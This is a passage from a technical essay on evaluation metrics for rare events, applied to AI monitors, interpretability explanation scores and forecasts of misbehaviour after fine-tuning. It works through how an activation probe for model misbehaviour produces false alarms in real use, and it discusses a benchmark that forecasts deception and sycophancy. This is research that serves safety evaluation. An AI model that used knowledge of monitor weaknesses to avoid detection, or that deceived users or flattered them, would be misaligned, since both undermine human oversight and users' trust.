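| 1% | 32% | 32 times | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 178 times | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

For the rarer events, the forecaster's advantage over chance grows from about 6 times to 178 times, while the Peirce score falls by almost two thirds. The Peirce score falls because the forecaster misses a larger share of these events. Its advantage over chance grows because a random forecaster's hit rate falls much faster.

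Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, designed the measure in the last column so that it would not shrink to zero merely because events are rare. With $H$ for the hit rate and $F$ for the false alarm rate, it is

$$\text{EDI} = \frac{\ln F - \ln H}{\ln F + \ln H}$$

It is 0 for random forecasts and at most 1. As events become rarer, it approaches $(1-k)/(1+k)$, which is 0.6 in this example. It thus measures how quickly the hit rate falls, so it can stay near 0.6 even as the hit rate approaches 0. An earlier version used the base rate in place of $F$ and gave a perfect score for always forecasting "yes".

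Ferro and Stephenson require evaluators to first adjust the forecaster's threshold until there are as many warnings as events, because otherwise the limit may have no clear meaning. Evaluators can't do this for a forecaster like Finley, who gave only labels and issued 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes. The index also equals 1 whenever the forecaster misses no events, even if they issue false alarms for half of the non-events. A symmetric version avoids this, but it is undefined if any of the four counts in the table is zero, which happens often in small tests of rare events.

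The index also leaves out the constant $h$, which Ferro and Stephenson say may matter. The index is suited to testing whether a forecaster's skill persists as events become more extreme. Someone deciding whether to use a detector needs to know its hit rate and number of false alarms.

### Test sets resampled to half events

A score can also change just because events make up a different share of the test set, even if they are no harder to predict. Ferro and Stephenson give an example with 1,000 cases and 100 events, in which a forecaster has a hit rate of 55% and a false alarm rate of 5%. In a second period there are 300 events and both rates are the same. Her accuracy falls from 91% to 83% and her F1 rises from 0.55 to 0.66, though her skill hasn't changed. The Peirce score stays at 0.50. Any metric that depends only on the hit rate and false alarm rate is unaffected, including balanced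 accuracy and the area under the ROC curve.

This matters for any test set to which the evaluator has added events. Suppose an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, flags 90% of the runs in which the model misbehaves and 1% of the others. Its precision is

$$\frac{pH}{pH + (1-p)F}$$

The table compares a test set, where half of the runs contain misbehaviour, with real use, where one run in 1,000 does. No-skill levels are in brackets.

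| Metric | Half of runs | One run in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.9% (50%) | 8.3% (0.1%) |
| Accuracy | 94.5% (50%) | 99.0% (99.9%) |
| F1 | 0.94 (0.67) | 0.15 (0.002) |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.94 (0.5) | 0.07 (0.001) |
| Heidke score | 0.89 (0) | 0.15 (0) |
| Peirce score | 0.89 (0) | 0.89 (0) |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.945 (0.5) | 0.945 (0.5) |

In 100,000 real runs, 100 contain misbehaviour, and the probe catches 90 of them. It also raises 999 false alarms, so about 11 of every 12 alarms are false. Someone who saw only the balanced test results would expect about one alarm in 90 to be false.

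The remedy is to measure the hit rate and the false alarm rate on the balanced set, then calculate precision from those rates and the base rate expected in use. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* uses the same relationship to predict how a precision-recall curve will change with the base rate, and notes that this does not seem to be well known.

The calculation requires an accurate false alarm rate, which a balanced set may not provide. If 10 of 1,000 harmless runs cause alarms, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate is about 0.5% to 1.8%, and precision in real use could be anywhere from 5% to 16%. If none of the 1,000 causes an alarm, precision on the test set is 100%, but the actual false alarm rate could still be 0.3%, in which case three quarters of the alarms in real use would be false. Harmless runs are usually easy to collect, so there is little reason to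 limit them to the number of failures.

Resampling also assumes that the chosen events are typical of all events and the chosen non-events typical of all non-events. Ferro and Stephenson compare it to judging a year's rain forecasts on winter days alone. If the harmless runs in a test are all simple conversations but the probe will monitor long programming tasks, its false alarm rate may be quite different in use. Adjusting for the base rate cannot correct this difference, which can affect the ROC area as much as precision.

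### Precision-recall curves or ROC curves

The probe's ROC area is 0.945 whether or not most of its alarms are false. For this reason, many researchers advise using the area under the precision-recall curve when events are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this advice is wrong as a general rule. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing for it, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make it. The paper most often miscited in this way argues that the precision-recall *curve* can be more informative, but does not argue for using the area under it.

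Their own argument starts by writing both areas in the same form. For an event to which the model gives a score of $t$, let $F(t)$ be the share of non-events that score higher and $A(t)$ the share of all cases that score higher. Then

$$\text{ROC area} = 1 - \text{mean of } F(t)$$

$$\text{precision-recall area} = 1 - (1-p) \times \text{mean of } \frac{F(t)}{A(t)}$$

where both means are over the events. (If the scores carry no information, $F(t)$ and $A(t)$ are equal and the second area is $p$.) Apart from the fixed base rate, the only difference is the division by $A(t)$. Near the top of the ranking $A(t)$ is small, so false alarms there count for much more.

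Suppose a test has 1,000 runs and 10 failures. Moving a failure up one place, past a harmless run, always adds about 0.0001 to the ROC area. Average precision rises by 0.05 if the highest-ranked failure moves from second place to first, but by only 0.000004 if the lowest-ranked failure moves from 501st to 500th. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between ROC area and average precision should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the events are.

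They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are expensive and only the top of the ranking will be used, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for costly tests. For cancer screening they recommend the ROC area, because the missed cases have low scores and the precision-recall area hardly reflects them. They also prefer the ROC area for comparing models before anyone knows how people will use them.

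They also object to how precision-recall area treats groups with different base rates. In a simulation, events made up 5% of one group and 1% of the other, and the researchers repeatedly chose whichever small change to the ranking most improved a given metric. Choosing by ROC area improved the ranking within both groups, while choosing by precision-recall area favoured the group with more events and, in the more realistic version of the simulation, made the ranking within the other group worse. Results on four real data sets agreed with the simulation where the groups' base rates differed more, but were mixed where the rates were similar. A safety evaluator who pools test environments with very different failure rates could have the same problem.

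McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone does not settle the choice between ROC area and precision-recall area. But when events are rare, people can often inspect only the top of the ranking. At one failure per 1,000 runs, a false alarm rate of 10% means about 100 false alarms for every failure, and 90% of the width of the ROC curve lies beyond that point. Precision-recall area is therefore often more relevant for a monitor whose alarms go to a small team of reviewers, and the hit rate at the number of alarms the team can handle is probably better than either.

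McDermott and colleagues also dismiss the complaint that ROC areas look misleadingly high, since comparing models depends on the differences between their scores, not on how high the scores are. That is fair when all the models are tested on the same data, but it doesn't help a reader who sees a single score and wants to know whether a detector is good enough to use.

The no-skill level of the precision-recall area makes it awkward to compare across targets, since 0.10 is excellent at a base rate of 0.1% and worthless at 10%. Flach and Kull (2015), in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, propose rescaling both axes. They object that the ordinary area takes an arithmetic mean of precision, whereas the F1 score uses a harmonic mean, and in their experiments the ordinary area could easily favour models with a lower expected F1. Their *precision gain* is

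$$\frac{\text{precision} - p}{(1-p) \times \text{precision}}$$

and recall gain has the same form. Precision gain is in fact the skill score from earlier sections applied to the reciprocal of precision, with the base rate as the reference. A forecast without information has a precision gain of 0 at any base rate, which is the attraction that Snorkel AI's *Improving upon Precision, Recall, and F1 with Gain metrics* (2022) describes as a universal baseline.

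Precision gain has a drawback on sparse targets because it does not depend on the base rate. Substituting the formula for precision reduces it to $1 - F/H$. The probe's precision gain is therefore 0.989 both on the balanced set and in real use, although its precision falls from 98.9% to 8.3%. Precision gain helps in comparing detectors across tasks, but anyone who has to deal with the alarms also needs the ordinary precision.

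### What the errors cost

In real use the probe is right in 99.0% of runs, and a constant forecast of "never" is right in 99.9%. Whether this difference matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If every alarm automatically cancels a customer's job, and the misbehaviour would do about as much harm as a cancelled job, then the 999 false alarms do far more harm than the 90 hits prevent. In that case accuracy ranks the two forecasts correctly, and it would be better to switch the probe off.

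Suppose instead that each alarm leads to an inspection, which always prevents the harm. Over 100,000 runs, the probe requires 1,089 inspections and misses 10 harms. Doing nothing misses all 100 harms, and inspecting everything requires 100,000 inspections. The probe is therefore better than doing nothing if one miss is worse than about 12 inspections (1,089/90), and better than inspecting everything if one miss is less bad than about 9,900 inspections (98,911/10). Between these limits, the probe is the best of the three options despite its lower accuracy.

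JWGFVR describes a skill score for this purpose called *relative value*. It compares expected costs instead of errors, and its reference is either always acting or never acting, whichever has the lower expected cost.

| Cost of a miss, in inspections | Best policy without information | Relative value of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never inspect | −0.21 |
| 100 | Never inspect | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | Either | 0.89 |
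| 10,000 | Always inspect | −0.01 |

The relative value peaks at 0.89, the probe's Peirce score, when a miss costs as much as $1/p$ inspections, here 1,000. The Peirce score therefore measures a detector's value to someone with exactly that cost ratio. If a miss costs only as much as 10 inspections, using the same probe is worse than ignoring it unless its threshold can be raised. Evaluators often don't know the costs, and costs may vary between users, so meteorologists usually plot relative value over a range of cost ratios and let each user find their own.

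## Scoring explanations that predict when a feature is active

Interpretability researchers can test an explanation of a feature by treating it as a forecast. If the explanation is "legal Latin", a reader can use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the accuracy of those predictions shows how good the explanation is. The target is often much sparser than Finley's tornadoes. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) ran 10 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) through a language model. In one large set of features, about 30% were active no more than 200 times, which is at most one token in 50,000.

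### From a description to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the standard method, *simulation scoring*. It has four steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the network and record how strongly the feature activates on each token.
2. Show a language model, the *explainer*, some fragments in which the feature is active, and ask it for a short description of what they have in common.
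3. Give the description and some other fragments to a second model, the *simulator*. Without seeing the real activations, it predicts one for every token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the neurons (individual units) of GPT-2 and to score the explanations. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a summary of the work, reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority scored poorly. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, gives an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in one layer.

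Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers now mostly explain features from *sparse autoencoders* instead. These are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's internal activations from a much larger set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. In the autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 of the many thousands of features were active on any token. The scoring method has changed less. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses a newer model, Gemini Flash, to predict activations from 0 to 10, but still scores the predictions by correlation.

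Simulation is expensive because the simulator must predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues proposed several cheaper methods. In *detection*, the scoring model reads the explanation and a fragment, and predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in the fragment. In *fuzzing*, some tokens are marked, and the scoring model predicts whether the marks are on the tokens where the feature is active. They estimate that scoring 100,000 features with a Llama model costs about $590 by detection, $680 by fuzzing and $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation. Fuzzing scores also agreed best with human ratings of 81 explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

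These methods treat an explanation as a yes/no classifier. Paulo and colleagues justify this by arguing that most of a sparse feature's variance comes from whether it is active at all. That depends on how much its strength varies when it is active. Suppose a forecaster knows exactly where a rare feature is active, and always predicts its average strength there. If $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the active strengths divided by their mean, she removes a share of about

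$$\frac{1}{1+\kappa^2}$$

of the best constant's squared error. This is 80% when $\kappa$ is 0.5, but only 50% when $\kappa$ is 1. For features whose strength varies a lot, a yes/no score therefore leaves out much of what there is to explain.

### A feature active on one token in 1,000

Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of a million tokens, with its activation coded as 1 or 0. A simulator given the explanation flags 1,600 tokens as active, 800 of them correctly. Its 800 false alarms and 200 missed active tokens add up to 1,000 errors, the same number that a constant forecast of "never active" makes.

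| Forecast | Accuracy | F1 | Correlation | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Never active" | 99.9% | 0 | undefined | 1,000 |
| 1 on flagged tokens, 0 elsewhere | 99.9% | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 on flagged tokens, 0 elsewhere | 99.9% | 0.62 | 0.63 | 600 |

The explanation is no more accurate than always predicting that the feature is inactive. However, the feature is active on half of the tokens the explanation flags, compared with one in 1,000 overall, a 500-fold increase. The explanation's F1 of 0.62 is also far above the no-skill level of 0.002 at this base rate.

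The squared error depends on what the simulator predicts for the flagged tokens. If it predicts 1, the 800 false alarms and 200 misses add up to 1,000, the same as the constant forecast. But only half of the flagged tokens are active, so the better prediction is 0.5. Each flagged token then contributes 0.25, for a total of 1,600 × 0.25 + 200 = 600. The explanation removes 40% of the constant's error with this correction and none without it. (The best constant, 0.001, has almost the same total error as zero, 999.)

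The 40% is also the square of the correlation, as with the recalibrated forecasts earlier. Correlation suits simulation scoring because it doesn't depend on scale, and a simulator that knows only the description has little basis for guessing how large the activations are. Someone who wants to use the predicted activations, not just compare explanations, should also report the squared-error skill.

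For rare features with yes/no predictions, the correlation has a simple approximation:

$$r \approx \sqrt{\text{precision} \times \text{recall}}$$

Correlation is roughly the geometric mean of precision and recall, which in the example is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.8}$, or 0.63. F1 is their harmonic mean, so the two usually give similar results. Both fall if an explanation is too broad (low precision) or too narrow (low recall).

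### Two tests of the metrics

Many other metrics detect only one of these faults. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) collected 18 metrics, most from published studies, and gave each two sanity tests. Both tests start from the correct labels, which mark whether the concept in the explanation is present in each input.

The *missing-labels test* deletes a random half of the positive labels, as if the explanation were too narrow. The *extra-labels test* doubles the number of positive labels by adding new ones at random, as if the explanation were too broad. A good metric should fall in both cases. The table shows how each test affects a perfect explanation of the feature above, which scores 1 on every metric before the labels are changed.

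| Metric | Half of the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Verdict of Oikarinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.999 | Fails both tests |
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | Fails missing labels |
| Recall | 0.50 | 1 | Fails extra labels |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 | Fails extra labels |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Passes |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | Passes |

Oikarinen and colleagues required a metric's score to drop by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of the neurons. They applied the tests to real neurons from vision and language models, and to idealised neurons that matched a concept perfectly. Five metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of inputs where concept and activation both occur, divided by the number where either occurs). Two gave inconclusive results, and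 the other eleven failed.

Most of the failures occur because the feature is rarely active. In the example, the extra labels produce 1,000 false alarms among 999,000 inactive tokens, so the false alarm rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points and balanced accuracy falls by only 0.05. If the feature were active on 20% of tokens, doubling the labels would lower balanced accuracy to 0.875, a noticeable drop. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern in their idealised neurons. When the neurons were active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels test. As the neurons became rarer, the drop in the failing metrics shrank towards zero.

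The area under the ROC curve fails for the same reason as balanced accuracy. Both are good for detecting whether a forecast has any information, but they hardly change when an explanation is twice as broad as it should be.

The cut-off of 0.001 is a matter of judgement. With enough data, balanced accuracy would still score the correct explanation 0.0005 higher than the broad one. But few evaluations are precise enough to measure such a small difference, and Oikarinen and colleagues report that their conclusions don't depend on particular settings of the tests. They present passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric. Cosine similarity, for example, passes but is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation.

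Another test of the metrics used neurons whose function was known, such as those in the last layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. A good metric should give correct pairs of neuron and explanation higher scores than incorrect pairs. On a scale where perfect separation is 1 and guessing is close to 0, correlation did best with 0.88. F1 scored 0.81, accuracy 0.72 and recall 0.67. Rank correlation, which some studies of sparse autoencoders have used, scored only 0.09, because most of the inputs it ranks for a rare feature are ones on which the feature is inactive.

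### Taking half the examples from the strongest activations

The correlations in published simulation scores often come from samples that over-represent active tokens. A random sample of 640 tokens would contain, on average, less than one active token for the feature above, so evaluators use *top-and-random sampling*, in which half of the fragments are the ones where the feature activates most strongly and the other half are random. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version in which the simulator gets five fragments of each kind, each 64 tokens long. This version skips any feature whose activation varies in fewer than 20 of 50,000 fragments, so the rarest features get no score.

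This sampling changes the base rate. Suppose that each of the five top fragments has four active tokens and the random fragments have none. The feature is then active on 20 of 640 tokens, or 3.1%, instead of 0.1%. If the simulator still catches 80% of active tokens at the same false alarm rate, its precision rises from 50% to 97% and its correlation from 0.63 to 0.88. The constant forecast's squared error per token also becomes 30 times larger, so neither the score nor the reference applies to ordinary text.

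The sampling can also reverse the ranking of two explanations. A blog post by the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". One explanation could be too broad ("the word 'stop'") and another too narrow ("'stop' after 'don't'"). Suppose "stop" occurs 400 times in a million tokens, the feature is active on 100 of these, and 60 of the 100 follow "don't".

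| Explanation | Precision | Recall | Correlation on all text | Correlation on top-and-random fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | 25% | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 100% | 60% | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The last column assumes that each of the five top fragments contains one active "stop" and that three of these follow "don't". An inactive "stop" occurs on average 0.2 times in 640 tokens, so about five samples in six contain none. In those samples the broad explanation gets a perfect score, even though it is wrong three times out of four on ordinary text.

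In the tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, correlation passed with uniform sampling but failed the extra-labels test with top-and-random sampling, where the extra labels lowered the score for only 60% of real neurons. On neurons with known functions, correlation's result fell from 0.88 to 0.66. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier result. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited the GPT-4 explanations and found a precision of 0.64 even among the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 rated as well explained.

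Mixing a neuron's top fragments with other fragments also creates groups with different base rates, so a forecast based only on each group's base rate can score well. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 400 of the neurons in OpenAI's data. GPT-4's simulations had an average correlation of 0.160. The data list each neuron's five top fragments first, and a rule that predicts "active" throughout those five and "inactive" afterwards scored 0.227. An oracle forecast that used each fragment's actual average activation, but no information about individual tokens, scored 0.288.

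Chen's rule shows that a correlation of 0.2 on such data can be reached without any skill at locating the feature within a fragment. It is not evidence that GPT-4 cheated, because GPT-4 did not see the order of the fragments. Chen recommends splitting the correlation into the part due to differences between fragments and the part due to differences between tokens in the same fragment. Chen also tested a newer simulator called Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. Jev scored 0.197 on these neurons, 0.037 more than GPT-4, and 0.027 of that lead came from differences between fragments.

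Detection and fuzzing usually change the base rate even more, because half of the test items are active and half inactive. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports F1 on the grounds that accuracy misleads when a feature is mostly inactive. F1 accounts for this rarity only if active items are also rare in the test set, but the paper's test sets have 50 active and 50 inactive fragments. The no-skill F1 on such a set is 0.67, so a score of 0.70 is barely better than no explanation.

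Evaluators can correct precision for the feature's real frequency, as with the misbehaviour probe earlier, but for a very rare feature this may require too many random tokens. It is easier to search a large text for tokens that fit the explanation and check how often the feature is active on them, which estimates precision directly. The active examples should also include weak activations, because Paulo and colleagues found that explanations written from the strongest examples did worse on weaker ones. A test that used only the strongest examples would not reveal this fault.

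How often features are active also matters when evaluators average scores across them. Quirke and colleagues compared ordinary features with binary ones, which can only be on or off. In a plain average of fuzzing scores, the binary features did at least as well. When features were weighted by how often they were active, the binary ones did slightly worse, because some of them were active on more than half of all tokens and were hard to explain. Someone who wants to explain what a model is doing on a given text probably needs the weighted average, because it describes a typical activation rather than a typical feature.

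### Other references and what they test

Comparing an explanation's predictions with a constant forecast tests whether they are better than knowing only that the feature is rare. Comparisons with several other baselines are also used, and each tests something different.

| Reference | Question |
|---|---|
| Constant forecast | Are the predictions better than knowing how rare the feature is? |
| Random predicate with the same coverage | Is the explanation better than its breadth alone would make it? |
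| Shuffled explanation | Does the score depend on having this feature's explanation? |
| Rule or model with no explanation | How much do the test examples give away? |
| Random features | Did training make the features easier to explain? |
| Activation frequency alone | Does anything else about a feature help to predict its effects? |

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) explains single weights, the numbers a network multiplies its activations by. Each explanation is a *predicate*, a short program that returns "true" or "false" for each token. The test sets the weight to zero at every token, then restores it only where the predicate is true. The *recovery* is the share of the damage to the model's predictions that this restoration repairs. The *inverse* is the share repaired by restoring the weight only where the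 predicate is false. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse.

A random predicate has a score about equal to its *coverage*, the share of tokens where it is true. For example, a predicate that is true on a random 10% of tokens has an expected recovery of about 0.1 and an inverse of about 0.9, so it scores about 0.1. A predicate that is always true gets a perfect score even though it explains nothing, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim reject predicates with a coverage above 0.5. They call a weight interpretable if its best predicate scores at least 0.75.

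This rule still treats broad and narrow predicates alike below the limit. With coverage $p$ as the reference, the skill is

$$\frac{\text{score} - p}{1-p}$$

A score of 0.75 corresponds to a skill of 0.75 for a predicate that covers 1% of tokens, but only 0.50 for one that covers half of them. Reporting skill, or at least coverage, would make the explanations easier to compare.

The chosen predicates also need to be scored on new text, because the researchers kept the best of 100 candidates that a language model proposed for each weight. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, 12.0% of weights passed on the text used to choose the predicates and 5.0% passed on new text. Only 0.4% passed reliably over ten further samples. In a model trained to have mostly zero weights, the corresponding figures for the nonzero weights were 37.3%, 35.3% and 15.0%. A score can also be low because the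 language used to write the explanation is too limited. For one weight involved in closing quotation marks, the best predicate that used only the current token scored −0.98, while one that could look back over eight tokens scored 0.83.

The shuffled-explanation baseline gives the simulator the explanation of a different feature. If the score hardly changes, it cannot have come from the content of the explanation. Chen tested this on 49 features of GPT-2, using 64-token windows cut from ordinary web text at random positions, half of them around active tokens. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019, so both used the explanations.

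A shuffled explanation can be too weak a baseline because it may mislead the simulator. Chen also trained a small network to predict activations from explanations and text. It scored 0.526 on new features, and a copy trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% of that. With shuffled explanations, the first network kept only 31% of its score, which suggests that the explanations accounted for most of its success. The comparison with the copy is a better measure of what the explanations added, since both networks could learn everything else in the data.

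A rule that ignores the explanation can score well by exploiting how the examples were made. Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their explanations, stores fuzzing results for many features. Chen took 500 of them at random, all from GPT-2. Their active examples are 17 tokens long and usually have the strongest activation on the middle token. The language models that scored the explanations had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838, while answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.979.

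Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. If the marks on inactive examples were instead in random places, the rule would score 0.880 and no longer have a clear advantage. But another rule, which only counts the marks, scored 0.969 and does not depend on their positions. The usual no-skill level of 0.5 is therefore much too low a baseline for these data.

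The pattern's existence doesn't show that the language models exploited it. In the few items where the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely gave that answer. Jev's simulation scores on the Neuronpedia examples also ranked the features similarly to its scores on ordinary text (rank correlation 0.73), although they were higher on average (0.478 against 0.331). The published scores may still be useful for comparing features, but their absolute values are a poor measure of how good the explanations are. When windows were positioned randomly, the best rule based on one fixed position scored only 0.015, so new evaluations can easily avoid the problem.

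**Random features.** An explanation can pass all of these comparisons even if the feature is of no interest. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built autoencoders that constrained the features' directions or activation patterns to random values. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. With the random version as the reference, the fully trained autoencoders have a skill of (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.23.

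The explanations may all be accurate, since even a random direction can respond to a pattern that is easy to describe. But the comparison with random features suggests that high explanation scores are weak evidence that training the autoencoder has found the concepts the model uses. Scores based on a feature's effects may be more informative. When Paulo and colleagues changed features and measured how well an explanation described the resulting change in the model's output, trained features clearly did better than random ones.

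A random reference should be as sparse as the real target. *Prediction is not Explanation* (2025) tested whether word representations from the language model BERT can predict which properties people associate with a concept. One reference replaced the table of properties with random numbers. Another kept the number of properties for each concept but chose them at random. The second scored significantly higher, though neither contained anything to learn about the concepts. Anyone comparing the two would wrongly conclude that BERT represents one set of random properties better than the other. The equivalent reference for a feature moves its 1,000 activations to random tokens.

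Some researchers forecast what a feature does instead of when it is active. *Steering* means adding a feature's direction to a model's activations to change its output, and it often has side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict these side effects for 300 features in each of four language models. The targets included how consistent the effect was across texts and how many other features it disturbed.

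Duan measured success by rank correlation. A constant forecast is useless as a baseline for this measure because it gives no ranking. The simplest alternative is to rank features by how often they are active. Duan compared this baseline and a second one, based on how strongly features activate, with a regression on other properties, such as how close a feature's direction is to those of other features.

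| Model | Gain in rank correlation over frequency | Gain over activation strength |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Activation strength was a stronger baseline than frequency in all four models, so comparing the regression with frequency alone would have overstated its gain, by more than half in GPT-2. The regression still beat both baselines, but its practical value was more limited. When Duan used the predictions to pick features for steering on new texts, the chosen features in GPT-2 had more consistent effects and disturbed fewer other features than the rejected ones did. In Llama, their only advantage was disturbing fewer other features, and in Pythia it was having more consistent effects.

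### Loss recovered

Researchers also judge an autoencoder by how well it preserves the model's behaviour. They replace the activations in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and measure the model's log loss in predicting the next token. The usual summary is the *loss recovered*:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{reconstruction}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

This is a skill score in which the original model counts as perfect and the reference is *zero ablation*, which sets all the activations in the layer to zero. Like any constant, zero carries no information about the text, but it may be a poor choice of constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model. The later layers may never have received such an input, so the model can make much worse predictions than it would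 if the information were only missing.

One common alternative is *mean ablation*, which uses the average activation. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduces another, *optimal ablation*, which uses the constant that gives the model the lowest loss.

| Reference | Loss with the reference | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 95% |
| Mean | 5.0 | 85% |
| Best constant | 4.0 | 70% |

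The autoencoder is the same in each row. Two autoencoders for the same layer will rank in the same order whichever reference the evaluator chooses, but comparisons between layers or models can change, because zero ablation raises the loss more in some layers and models than in others. Quirke and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the raw increase in loss, which is 0.3 here.

The mean is not always a stronger reference than zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image-recognition networks, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean. The mean is the constant that minimizes squared error on the activations themselves, but a different constant may minimize the loss on the whole network's predictions, which is the loss used here. Li and Janson prove that their constant does at least as well as zero,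 the mean or randomly drawn activations. That constant has to be chosen using training text, since otherwise it would be an oracle constant.

A good reconstruction score, even when measured against the best constant prediction, is weak evidence that an autoencoder has learned the right features. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data for which they knew the true features. Three of the four types they tried explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of those features.

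## Forecasting misbehaviour in language models

Before training or releasing a language model, developers want to know how it will misbehave. Several recent studies try to forecast this, and publish enough detail for a reader to work out what a simple baseline forecast would have scored.

### Predicting the effects of training data

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. It can cause misbehaviour that someone reading the examples would not expect. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests whether anyone can predict this misbehaviour before fine-tuning. Its benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has over 5,000 questions. Each names a model, a dataset and a *failure mode*, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and asks for the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure mode more common.

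To determine the outcome, the researchers ask the model 200 multiple-choice questions about the failure mode, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. Each question has one misaligned answer. The case counts as an event if the model picks misaligned answers more often after fine-tuning, and the increase is both statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after harmless training. An event is therefore a change in test answers, which may not match behaviour in real conversations.

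Forecasters learn from the 12 least capable of the 17 models on 20 datasets. The test set pairs the five most capable models with nine other datasets, so it shares no model or dataset with the training set. Events make up 574 of the 2,336 training cases (24.6%) and 95 of the 426 test cases (22.3%).

Chen and colleagues list seven baselines. Four do not use the data: always 0, always 1, always 0.5, and a random choice between 0 and 1. The fifth is a group-frequency forecast, which predicts each failure mode's frequency in the training cases. The other two are majority votes, one over all training cases with the same failure mode and one over the weaker models fine-tuned on the same dataset. The list does not include the overall training frequency, which is the best constant forecast anyone could have known in advance.

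The counts are enough to calculate each constant's score on the test set. The constant 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.250, and "never" scores 0.223. The training frequency of 24.6% scores 0.174, almost the same as the oracle constant's 0.173. Calculating the score of the failure-mode frequency requires the individual cases, but Chen and colleagues report it as 0.153.

The table compares five forecasters with these references. In the *decomposed forecaster*, a language model reads the dataset and rates how strongly the data pushes towards the failure mode and towards misbehaviour in general. A logistic regression then combines the two ratings with the failure mode's training frequency and the target model's rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning. GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four signals in its prompt. The other three forecasters are versions of Inkling, an open model. The Brier scores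 and ROC areas are published, and the skill scores are calculated from them.

| Forecaster | ROC area | Brier score | Skill against 0.5 | Skill against training frequency | Skill against failure-mode frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Inkling, trained on outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Inkling, trained on its own reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 | 0.29 | −0.02 | −0.16 |
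| Inkling, without this training | 0.553 | 0.190 | 0.24 | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 | 0.18 | −0.19 | −0.35 |

All five seem to have skill if the reference is 0.5. Two of them beat the training frequency, and only the decomposed forecaster beats the failure-mode frequency. (The paper gives its Brier score as 0.134 in the main results but 0.140 in one comparison, which would lower its skill there from 0.12 to 0.08.)

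GPT-5.6 Sol ranks the cases almost as well as the decomposed forecaster but has the worst Brier score, another case of good ranking with negative skill. Its prompt included the failure mode's training frequency, and it would have scored about 0.153 if it had just repeated that number. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to past outcomes, and a similar correction would probably help GPT-5.6 Sol a lot.

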